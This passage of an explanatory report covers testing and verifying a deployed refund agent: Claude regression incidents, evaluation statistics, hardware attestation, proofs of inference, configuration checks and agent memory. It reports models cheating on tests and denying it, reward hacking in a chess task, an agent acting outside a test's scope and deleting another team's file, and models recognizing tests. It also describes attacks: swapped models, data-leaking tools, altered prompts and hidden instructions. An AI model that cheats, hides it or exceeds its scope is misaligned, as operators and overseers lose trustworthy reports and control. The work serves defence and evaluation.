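The compiler bug was difficult to reproduce because its appearance depended on how many requests a server was handling together (the batch size) and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until 26 August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Mike Hearn, a commenter whom InfoQ quotes, remarked on an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code against a known answer. A unit test could have checked directly whether the most probable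 token was still among the candidates, without relying on a few bad tokens to lower a benchmark score, but it would have had to run at one of the affected batch sizes.

Complaints about Claude rose on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since written more sensitive tests and now runs them continuously on the systems that serve customers, where they can detect faults such as the routing error.

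### A prompt line that passed weeks of testing

In April 2026 Anthropic published a similar account of problems with Claude Code, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It describes three changes, each to a different part of the product.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much faster answers, and it judged the gain in speed worth the loss in quality. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. In this case the tests had detected the drop in quality, but the company had misjudged how much its customers cared about it.

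The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning at every later turn too, so Claude Code kept working while losing the record of why it had taken its earlier steps. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug.

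On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for two versions of the model, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

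The company now runs a broad suite of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's prompt. It has also promised gradual releases and waiting periods for any change that might make the model less capable. The retailer could start testing every prompt change this way immediately, since even a one-line edit can affect tasks it doesn't mention.

### A test suite for the refund agent

The retailer's 500 past claims are a good start. Each becomes a fixed task with the customer's message, the order record, the warehouse log and the action the agent should take. The agent runs with its saved memory loaded, against a copy of the payment system that records refunds without sending money. The retailer resets that copy before every run so one run cannot affect the next.

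Most past claims are probably easy, so the retailer should add difficult ones, such as a claim for $210, a return that the warehouse has not logged, and a customer who insists that a manager has already approved the payment. It should also keep the tasks private. The security company Gray Swan keeps its own tests private so that they stay out of models' training data, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

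Running each task once is not enough, because the same model can behave well in one run and badly in the next. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a single run would have had a 79% chance of showing nothing wrong, and five runs would all have been clean about 31% of the time. A tester would need 13 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

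The scoring should cover what the agent did as well as what it wrote. If the agent tells a customer that it has passed a claim to a clerk, the test program should check the clerk's queue for the claim and the payment log for a refund that should not be there. Asking the agent whether it followed the rules is a poor substitute. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models AISI tested for cheating on security tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

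Final answers alone can be misleading. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) had 22 models attempt 23 security tasks. They passed 41.5% of the time on average, but sometimes cheated, for example by looking up published solutions. Without cheating, they passed only 26.1% of the time. A strict instruction against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. That increase may be chance, since 1,518 runs works out to one run per model, task and prompt.

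Finding such cheating means reading long records of what agents did. NIST used software to read them and had people confirm each case of successful cheating that the software reported, but warned that the software could still have missed some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of this problem by building a detectable shortcut into each task, so that a program can tell when an agent takes it. The retailer could give its test agent access to the warehouse log and check whether it ever marks a return as received to pay a claim.

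### Setting the threshold first

The retailer should decide which results would block a new version before it sees any results. Otherwise it may face the same situation as OpenAI in April 2025, when the test results were good but some testers were uneasy and the launch was pending. For the refund agent, the rule might be that a person reviews the update if the agent makes even one payment on an unlogged return, and that the overall error rate must not rise by more than one percentage point.

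A small test can easily miss a large increase in errors, so finding no statistically significant increase is not enough to pass an update. Suppose the old version makes 10 errors on the 500 claims and the new one makes 12. The error rate rises by 0.4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 1.4 points to an increase of about 2.2. Because the true increase could be more than one point, the retailer needs more runs before it can conclude that the update meets its rule.

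Checking more measures, however, makes false alarms more likely. If the retailer compares 20 independent measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The retailer could base its decision on one or two measures and use the others to flag what needs a closer look. If all 20 must count, a false-alarm rate of 0.25% for each keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%.

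### How many runs are enough

Suppose the new version never pays on an unlogged return in n runs. If its true rate of wrong payments on such returns is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n. After 500 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 300 wrong payments a year for an agent that handles 50,000 such claims annually.

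Very small samples leave much more room. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that a chess game was a test of its ability, and it used a chess program in all 20 attempts. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" to the instructions, Astra used the program in none of 5 attempts. This is strong evidence that the definition made a difference. But five clean runs are compatible with a rate as high as 45%, so they don't show that the behavior has gone. (The 3/n shortcut overstates the limit for so few runs, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

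Comparing two versions takes more runs. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the number needed for each version is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates. The squared difference at the bottom makes small changes very expensive to detect:

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
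| 2% | 8% | 200 |
| 0.8% | 4.1% | 340 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 10% | 11.6% | 5,900 |
| 10% | 10.08% | 2.2 million |

The last two rows show the invented failure rates for Claude's routing error at its worst hour and at its start. No realistic test of finished tasks would have detected the error in early August. If Claude Code's prompt line lowered a pass rate from 80% to 77%, a test would have needed about 2,900 runs per version to detect the drop reliably. By running each of its 500 claims once, the retailer could reliably detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to about 5.3%, but it would usually miss a rise to 4%.

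Testing both versions on the same claims can reduce the number needed, because the retailer can compare their decisions claim by claim. In the best case, the new version repeats all the old one's errors and adds some of its own, and detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% then takes about 390 claims instead of 1,140. Random variation between runs makes this reduction smaller.

Repeating the same tasks increases the number of runs needed. An agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so five runs of one task provide less information about the overall failure rate than single runs of five tasks. With m runs per task, the total has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If ρ is 0.5 and the retailer runs each task five times, it needs three times as many runs, or 1,020 instead of 340. A few repeats are useful because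 they expose unstable behavior, but the retailer should use its remaining runs on new tasks.

### What a change of model can do

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

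Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to Faisal. An operator who replaced Neon with Flash would still be using a Google Gemini model, and might not have changed the agent's prompt, tools or permissions. The difference is large enough that about 15 independent runs of each model would usually reveal it. These rates do not predict how either model would handle refunds, but they are a good reason not to apply one model's approval to the other without testing.

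A newer model can also cheat less. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Rankings of models with similar scores are less certain because the intervals can be wide. For example, the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

### Failures that no task covers

Running a test suite more times doesn't help if it lacks the right task. Repeating OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o would not have measured sycophancy. Claude Code's bug with old reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a suite that replays conversations without pauses would never trigger it. The refund agent could fail in the same way when a customer replies a day later, so the retailer should add a task with a long gap between messages. It should also add a task for each failure it finds in real use.

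Records of real work can reveal some problems that a test suite misses. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, complained that Claude Code had got worse, citing 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 sessions, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Laurenzo blamed updates from February, before the earliest change in Anthropic's account, so that account may not explain the whole complaint. Such logs compare different work at different times, so an agent can appear to have got worse when its tasks have only become harder.

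Models may also recognize a test or assume that the people in it are simulated. In the AISI report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even in these cases.

An update that passes the suite should therefore start on a small share of real claims, with a clerk approving each payment. If the clerk finds no payments for unlogged returns in the first 300 claims, the true rate of such payments is probably below 1%. The retailer can then decide whether that is low enough to let the agent pay on its own.

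## Proving what software a server runs: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A trial on real claims can show how a new version behaves, but a retailer that rents its model cannot see what the provider's server has loaded. Remote attestation addresses this by having the server's hardware sign a report that contains a hash, called a measurement, of the loaded software. Apple uses this method to protect requests that iPhones and Macs send to its AI servers. It opened that service, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), in 2024 and began extending it to Google's data centers in 2026.

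### From startup to an encrypted request

Apple's devices run small models themselves and send harder requests to larger models in the cloud. A server has to decrypt a request before a model can process it, so encryption alone cannot keep the data from whoever controls the server. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's first technical account of the system, adds that a device normally has no way to detect that a cloud service's software has changed. PCC deals with both problems in five steps:

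1. *Secure boot.* As the server starts, each piece of software checks the signature on the next before running it. Only programs on a list that Apple has signed can run, and nobody can add to the list while the server is on.
2. *Measurement.* The server hashes the software it loads.
3. *Signed report.* A key rooted in the server's security chip vouches for the measurements. Apple inspects each server and then issues a certificate for its key, so an ordinary computer cannot pose as a PCC server.
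4. *Public log.* Apple publishes the measurements of every release in a transparency log, a public list that it can add to but cannot edit without detection.
5. *Encryption to approved servers only.* The user's device checks the certificates of several servers and compares their measurements with the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it.

For the second step, many machines chain the hashes in a protected register, the same way the retailer's log of tool changes does. Software can add to this register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program that starts late cannot remove the record of its own loading.

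Apple left remote logins and debugging tools out of PCC servers so that an administrator could not log in and change the software after it was measured at startup. If Apple itself wanted to run a release that copied users' data, it would have to list that release in the public log, or users' devices would refuse to send the servers anything. However, researchers may have to wait to examine a new release, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a measurement to publish the corresponding software. Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over the system that provisions the servers.

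### The parties to an attestation

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) sets out engineers' standard names for the parties. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to deal with the machine. In PCC, the server is the attester, and the user's device is both the verifier and the relying party. If the refund agent ran on an attested server, the payment system could be the relying party and leave the checking to a separate verifier.

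A verifier needs someone, usually the chip maker, to confirm that the signing key belongs to genuine hardware, and someone, usually the software's developer, to supply the expected measurements. Apple does both for the servers it builds.

The verifier also needs to know that the report is recent. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write a basic report as

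σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

where Sign uses a key that the hardware protects and the nonce is a random number that the verifier chooses for each check. Without the nonce, a server could save Monday's report, load different software and present the old report on Tuesday. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried this kind of replay on a software imitation of a security chip, and the check rejected it. It also caught a changed value standing in for a swapped model. Because the chip was an imitation, the trial shows that the protocol works but gives no evidence about attacks on real hardware.

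### What Apple added for Google's servers

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would run its most demanding AI requests on Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs). These chips support confidential computing, which means they can isolate a program in a trusted execution environment and attest to which program is running there. On the Intel processors, the isolated program is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Its memory stays encrypted, so Google's software outside the virtual machine cannot read it.

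Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the company does not rely on confidential computing alone. Someone with privileged access to the host machine can attack the virtual machine from outside, for example through side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as the timing of operations. Apple therefore extends its rules on publication and privileged access to everything on the machine, from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the host software to make this possible.

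If an attacker could leak users' data by taking over a component, that component's attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is a chip or key on which all the other checks depend. Google's servers contain its own Titan security chip as well as Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation features, so an attacker who stole one vendor's signing key should still fail another vendor's check.

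Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. A genuine chip will sign a valid report even when an attacker has it. The ledger lets Apple reject a machine that never belonged to the fleet. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview over the summer.

### Privacy and the identity of the model

Apple set five requirements for PCC, all meant to protect privacy. Servers must use personal data only to answer the request and then delete it. Technology, not just company policy, must enforce the guarantees. Staff must have no privileged access, even during an outage. An attacker must not be able to single out one user's requests. Outside researchers must be able to verify that these guarantees hold.

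None of the five lets a user determine which model answered. Apple protects the model's files against tampering in the same way as the code, so nobody should be able to swap the model on a running server. But Apple can put a different model in its next release and add that release to the log, and devices will accept it. This does not harm privacy, since researchers can inspect the new release as they did the old one. If the refund agent ran on such a service, however, its model could change while every check passed.

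An operator concerned about drift needs a stricter rule than the one Apple's devices apply. The retailer should accept only the measurement it approved and treat any other as a change to review, even if the provider has logged it. The log would still give the retailer advance notice of a new release, so it could test the release before moving the agent to it.

### Adding the weights to the report

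A measurement of the server's software may leave out the model's weights, because the server can load them later as data. Sokolov points out that many deployments do not yet measure them. Imamura describes how to measure them when the weights are secret but the server program is open source. The verifier reads the program's code and works out what the program's measurement should be. While loading the weights, the program hashes them and puts the result in the attestation report. The verifier can trust that hash because it has checked the program that computed it. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, customers can add their own measurements to one of the hardware registers on its Intel machines, and the hash could go there.

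If the retailer saved the weights' hash on the day it approved the refund agent, an exact comparison later would reveal weights rounded to 4 bits or lightly retrained, which the text-based tests often miss. The same program could add hashes of its serving settings and of any system prompt the provider inserts. The report must also be tied to the answers, or a provider could show a report from a server running the approved model and answer from another. PCC does this by encrypting each request to the attested server's key. Alternatively, a fresh report could include a hash of the request and the response.

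The hash of secret weights identifies a model without revealing whether it is any good. In October 2026 Imamura proposed attaching test results to it. The developer gives the weights to an audit program that runs in its own trusted execution environment. That program hashes the weights, runs a set of tests and signs a report that commits to

(H(W), C, v)

where W is the weights, C is the description of the tests and v is the result. The tests might measure how well the model resists instructions hidden in a customer's message. When the retailer later receives a report from the live server, it compares the two values of H(W). If they match, the model that earned the result is the one the server has loaded, and the retailer has never seen the weights.

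A developer could run twenty audits and publish the best one, so Imamura advises relying parties to specify the tests they require instead of accepting whatever results a developer presents. The prototype only scans Python code for security flaws on an Intel processor, whereas testing a large model would need a GPU that supports confidential computing. Even a full version would only report how the weights performed under the audit's own prompt and settings, so the retailer would still have to run its 500 past claims.

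### Attesting a whole agent

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a research system from the Technical University of Munich and the University of Lisbon that extends attestation to most of an agent's configuration. Omega is designed to run many agents in one confidential virtual machine while keeping them isolated from each other. Its attestation reports cover the platform, the GPU, the model, any LoRA adapters, the agent's code and a policy that limits the agent's tool calls.

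A program outside the agent enforces the policy. For the refund agent, the policy could allow one refund of up to $200 per task. The report includes the policy's hash, so if someone raised the limit for the holidays and forgot to lower it, the payment system could detect that the hash didn't match the authorized policy.

Hashing every component for every request would be slow, so Omega measures the stable parts once and reuses the values. After each task it hashes only the input, the user's policy and the result. Bodea and colleagues measured these times:

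| Part attested | Time |
|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | 8.3 seconds |
| Model | 15.6 seconds |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds |
| Input and output of a task | About 0.2 seconds |

So the first task would wait about 26 seconds for attestation, and later ones only a fraction of a second. In tests on shopping, social media and similar websites, with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, Omega took 7% longer per turn on average than ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than containers. Both figures exclude the time spent computing measurements. Omega was 5% to 20% faster than giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine.

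The prototype lacks the hardware privilege levels that are supposed to keep agents away from the monitoring software. Bodea and colleagues estimate that adding the levels would slow an agent by at most 0.03%, so the speed figures look credible. But nobody has yet tested the finished system's isolation.

Omega hosts the model itself, which a retailer that rents a closed model cannot do. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to attest part of the software around a rented model. The paper's agent reaches GPT-5.1 over the internet, and the attested part is a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs and outputs. Running in a trusted environment added 34% to response times on average, and each attestation report took about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.19 an hour instead of $0.01.

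Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a report as proof of safety. It shows that the guardrail ran, but one guardrail they tested recognized only 54% of unsafe content. Their design keeps the agent's prompt private and does not measure it. The retailer could include its prompt and tool list in the measured part to show a payment company that neither had changed, but the report would still not identify the model that answered.

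### What a valid report leaves open

An attestation report describes what a machine has loaded. The refund agent then reads customer messages, tool results and its own saved notes, all of which can change its decisions. Imamura describes a Linux feature that extends the record past startup by hashing files as programs open them. This works well for a software library with a known good version, but a customer's new message has no approved hash. Omega encrypts an agent's long-term memory and detects tampering by the cloud company, but it would also preserve a customer's false claim if the agent itself had saved it as store policy.

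Approved software can also be faulty. Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, describes a serious flaw that an outside researcher found in PCC. A server with a flaw in its approved software still produces a valid report. The compiler bug that spoiled some of Claude's answers in August 2025 would also have passed if Anthropic had approved the release that exposed it. Duddu and He note that a model inside trusted hardware may still reveal private inputs in its answers.

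Finally, attestation moves trust to the chip maker, since the verifier has to believe that the maker protects its keys and that the isolation works. Researchers have shown that people with physical access to such machines can sometimes defeat these protections and forge reports, so it matters who houses the server. Attestation also limits the choice of hardware. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that it ties customers to particular GPUs and does not extend to the AI chips that Google and Amazon design.

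This still seems a good exchange for most operators, because a reseller earns money each time it substitutes a cheaper model, while Intel and NVIDIA gain nothing from it. An operator worried about the chip maker itself, or about a government that can compel it, needs a different kind of evidence.

### Mathematical proof of inference

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without anyone having to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them as a hash does. After answering a request, it expresses the whole computation as equations between polynomials and proves that they hold. The verifier checks the equations at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so a false equation passes one check with a probability of at most d/q, where q is the number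 of points to choose from. This probability is negligible when q is around 2¹²⁴.

The difficulty is cost. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that proves a 32-billion-weight model's work on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Solberg and Song both compare their systems with Anthropic's FlashProve, which handles a much larger model:

| System | Model | Proving time relative to running the model | Designed to hide the weights |
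|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 41–50 times | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights) | About 72 times (reading the prompt only) | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | About 103 times | Yes |

The ratios are not strictly comparable, because the systems prove different things on different hardware, but confidential computing has far lower overhead by any measure. In earlier measurements that Song cites, it reduced throughput on an NVIDIA H100 by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one.

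Sable's proofs also need one exact result, which the rounding in ordinary models prevents, so Solberg replaces the model with a version that computes only in whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions chose the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The retailer would have to treat the whole-number version as a new model and test it before approving it. Sable suits only open-weight models, because each proof reveals a little about the weights and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them entirely.

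FlashProve-Next keeps the provider's normal arithmetic. It accepts any result within the expected rounding error and checks only a random sample of the steps, so at the default settings a provider could skip almost half the computation behind every answer, or replace almost half the tokens, and still pass. Lowering both limits to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song chose the defaults to catch cruder shortcuts, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model.

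Song suggests that the provider commit to its record of every response and then prove no more than 1% of them. Spot checks work well when a provider substitutes another model for only some requests. Suppose a provider sends a tenth of the retailer's requests to a cheaper model, and the retailer demands proofs for 30 randomly chosen responses. The provider cannot prove an answer that came from the cheaper model, so the chance that at least one proof fails is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. At Sable's price for a 4,096-token request, the 30 proofs would cost less than $2. An operator that uses an open-weight model could afford that every month, if it can find a provider willing to serve the whole-number version of the model.

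## Checking model, tools and prompt before each request: a simulated trial

A hardware report or a proof of inference protects nobody unless some program checks it and refuses to deal with a changed agent. Suppose the refund agent asks a payment company's agent to send money. The payment company would benefit from such a check, but it normally can't see what the retailer is running. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) reports that neither MCP nor A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, verifies an agent's identity, and that a scan of about 2,000 MCP servers found no authentication on any of them. Under A2A, an agent publishes an "Agent Card", but Otsuka and colleagues say the card only advertises the agent's name, address, skills and login requirements.

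In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) propose that the receiving organization compare the caller's configuration with an approved record before acting on a request. In their simulation, a simplified version of this check stopped every swapped model, replaced tool and altered prompt, but the simulation was much easier than a real deployment would be.

### The approved configuration inside an identity token

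Before any request, the retailer and the payment company exchange the public keys of their certificate authorities, which issue credentials to each company's agents. ATI then works in three steps:

1. The retailer's authority signs an identity token for the refund agent. The token contains the agent's public key, the approved model and tools, and a hash of the approved system prompt.
2. With each request, the machine hosting the agent sends a signed report of the model, tools and prompt it is running now.
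3. A program in front of the payment company's agent verifies the signatures and compares the report with the record in the token. If they differ, it refuses the request.

If someone deletes the rule about logged returns from the prompt, the refund agent still has its key and token, but the prompt's hash no longer matches, so the payment company refuses the request.

Parts of this idea are older. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) recommends that identity tokens include a field for attestation evidence. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) derives an agent's identity from a single hash of its prompt, tools and configuration. In a later draft standard, *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), the server that issues access tokens compares this hash with a registered one. If they differ, the agent gets no token until it registers again. Tokens should last about five minutes, so a changed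 agent soon loses access. ATI's separate entries also show whether the model, the tools or the prompt changed.

ATI has the receiving organization check the agent, a step that Nguyen and Husain did not find in any of the open-source tools they examined. But the retailer's own authority writes the record, so a match shows only that the agent is running what the retailer currently approves, which may not be what the payment company accepted in March. If the retailer approves a new model and issues a new token, the check will still pass. To detect such a change, the payment company should save the record it first accepted and review any token that differs from it.

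### Fourteen attacks, with and without the checks

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organizations, each with five agents modeled on university offices such as admissions and financial aid. They built the agents with six agent frameworks, which are software kits for connecting models to tools and to each other. The attack trials used only two of the organizations and two of the frameworks.

The 14 attacks included stolen certificates, repeated transactions and changes to an agent's configuration. The researchers wrote five versions of each attack and ran each version three times on each of five models. This made 75 trials per attack, though they dropped a few trials after software errors. Five judge models read the record of each trial and voted on whether the attack had failed. The judges agreed on 96% of their votes, but four of them were also among the models under test, so they sometimes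 judged their own trials.

The researchers added the checks in stages. These are the shares of trials in which the three attacks on an agent's configuration failed:

| Attack | No checks | Identity and certificate checks | Configuration checks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Replaced tool | 79% | 81% | 100% |
| Altered prompt | 27% | Not run | 100% |

The figures without configuration checks differ because models refuse some harmful instructions by themselves. The replaced tool, a web search, returned false content and an instruction to leak data, which the models usually didn't follow. The altered prompt also contained a harmful instruction, but models are trained to follow their system prompts, and they refused only 27% of the time. The swapped-in model, always GPT-3.5-Turbo, had no harmful instruction to refuse; it received ordinary requests and carried them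 out.

Refusals are an unreliable defense because they vary so much between models. When the researchers hid an instruction in an office's notes, two models never resisted it, while another resisted it 93% of the time. The five models tested, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or old by late 2026, so newer models may well refuse more or less often.

The average failure rate of the 14 attacks rose from 43% with no checks to 84% with all of them. The configuration checks raised it from 61% to 76%, and checks on identity, certificates and individual tool calls produced the rest of the gain. The researchers ran three of the attacks, including the altered prompt, at only some stages and inferred the other results. For the 11 attacks they ran at every stage, the average rose from 40% to 80%. These averages depend on which attacks the researchers chose, so they don't predict what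 share of real attacks ATI would stop.

The checks did not noticeably interfere with ordinary work. Agents completed 91% of harmless tasks without them and 92% with them, with 90 trials in each condition. But none of those tasks involved an agent that had received a harmless update. If the retailer corrected a spelling mistake in the refund agent's prompt, the hash would change, and the payment company would refuse every request until the retailer issued a new token.

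All the checks together took about 174 microseconds per request, or 0.02% of a model call that lasts one second. Verifying signatures took most of that time. Comparing the configuration took only 0.2 microseconds, not counting the time to hash the prompt. Prakash measured 2.35 milliseconds for a different set of identity checks in a real system with several agents, which is about 13 times as long but still less than 0.1% of the total response time.

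### What the 100% figures mean

The whole simulation ran as one program. When the researchers swapped an agent's model, the check compared the new model's name with the one recorded at setup. Two different names never match, so the 75 trials repeated a comparison whose result was certain. The trials confirm that the code works and runs before the model can act, but they don't show how often the check would catch a swap someone had tried to hide.

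Comparing names would also miss a change behind a fixed name, such as Together AI's redirection of requests for a Mistral model.

ATI's simulation identified the search tool by the names of its code module and function. This catches a replacement from a different module, but not a rewrite of the function under the same name. Version numbers can also miss changes. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. From day 22 onward, seven tools gave different results from their original ones, although every recorded server version stayed the same. Three of the seven changed once, through the software supply chain, and then remained stable. An Amazon Web Services recommendation tool kept moving further from its original answers.

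The prompt check is the strongest of the three because it hashes the text itself.

The simulation also left out the most original part of the design, which is checking the agent that sent the request. Itعchecked the first agent that the request reached instead. Nguyen and Husain have released a software package in which the receiving organization checks the sending agent, but their results come from the simulation, so they give no direct evidence about how well a payment company could detect a change in the retailer's agent.

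### What a real deployment would have to add

In a real deployment, the retailer's machine would produce the report and the payment company would have to decide whether to believe it. The standard design for remote attestation, IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, separates these roles, but the simulation combined them in one program. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that an attacker who controls the host could send a false report. That attacker could report the approved prompt's hash while running a different prompt.

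Hardware-signed reports would make this much harder. ATI's package writes its reports in the IETF's standard Entity Attestation Token format. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) extends this format to cover a hash of the model's weights. The hardware measures an isolated environment, and that environment measures the model, so the check doesn't rely on the agent's own report. The environment has to hash the prompt and tools as well. In the guardrail system that Jin and colleagues built, for example, the agent loads after the hardware has taken its measurement, so that measurement doesn't cover the agent.

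If the agent accesses its model through a cloud service, Messous's format can include only a model identifier, which the verifier matches against a statement from the provider. The payment company would then have to trust the provider.

Each report must also be recent, which the verifier can check with a nonce, and must belong to the request it accompanies. *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) specifies a proof for each request, which the agent signs with its private key. The proof names the recipient, includes a hash of the identity token, and expires within seconds or minutes. A deployment could add a hash of the report to this proof so that nobody could attach an approved agent's report to another agent's request.

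A tool's code needs to be checked wherever the operator can read it. Goswami's draft offers two levels of hashing. The default covers a tool's name, description and inputs, so developers can change the code without a new registration. The stricter level also covers the code, with comments and layout differences removed. A refund tool should probably use the stricter level because a small change to its code could send money to the wrong account.

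The payment company also has to require the approved configuration, because ATI's tokens may omit it. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026), the draft standard for these tokens, requires recipients to ignore any field they don't understand. A payment company whose software doesn't recognize ATI's extra fields could therefore accept the altered refund agent because its signature is valid. The draft also recommends that tokens last for hours and provides no way to revoke them. If the retailer withdraws its approval of a model at noon, a token issued that morning may still work in the afternoon, unless the two companies maintain their own list of canceled tokens.

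One check on arrival isn't enough for a long task. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes verifying an MCP server's identity when it connects, then using a separate monitor to compare its tools with a saved baseline. A caller can also change after it connects, so the payment company should ask for a new report before each payment. Even if a hardware report takes a tenth of a second, as it did for Jin and colleagues, customers would hardly notice the delay in a refund.

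### Instructions in data, later agents and memory

A perfect configuration check would still miss instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. In the simulation, attacks through an office's notes failed 51% of the time without any checks and 52% with all of them. *KYA* (2026) describes a system that hashes 18 fields of an agent's configuration, but it excludes changes in the documents an agent looks up, in a tool's environment and in a provider's model.

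In the simulation, the program checked the configuration of only the first agent a request reached, so unapproved agents later in the chain could also escape the check. The program did check every database read and write, which would still have limited what those agents could do. When one organization told another to alter its own records, these limits raised the share of failed attacks from 16% to 71%.

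Checking only the first and last agents in a chain is not enough. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proves that a single unverifiable agent in the middle breaks the verification of everything after it. Suppose one agent reads a customer's claim, a second summarizes it and a third pays it. If nobody can verify the second agent, proof that the third ran correctly doesn't show that the customer was owed the money.

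Zhou suggests rerunning some of an agent's recorded requests when hardware evidence isn't available. If 30 reruns all pass, for example, we can be 95% confident that at most about 9.5% of answers would fail. The method needs a model that gives nearly the same answer each time, but consistency varied by a factor of 5.8 across the nine models Zhou tested.

ATI's record also leaves out the agent's memory. Zhou's certificates, which stop working when an agent's tools change, exclude memory because it changes with each interaction. Including it would invalidate the refund agent's certificate whenever the agent saved a note. But with memory excluded, an agent with a false returns policy in its memory would still pass every check.

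## How accumulated memory changes an agent

A configuration check that leaves out memory has a large gap. In experiments, saved notes alone have made agents leak private information, write harmful code and pay refunds they should have refused.

### From a saved note to the model's input

If GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, finds while reviewing code that a version number has to match in three files, it can call a tool that saves this as a memory. According to GitHub (2026), a memory contains a subject, the fact, references to the lines of code that support it, and a reason for keeping it. When a Copilot agent next works on the same project, the software fetches the most recent memories and adds them to the prompt. The agent also gets an instruction to check the cited lines before relying on a memory.

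Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a different design, in which an agent reads and edits folders of text files with its ordinary file tools. Each folder holds up to 2,000 memories. Many other systems search by meaning. They convert every note and the new request into lists of numbers, then fetch the notes whose numbers are closest to the request's. Some also merge older notes into summaries.

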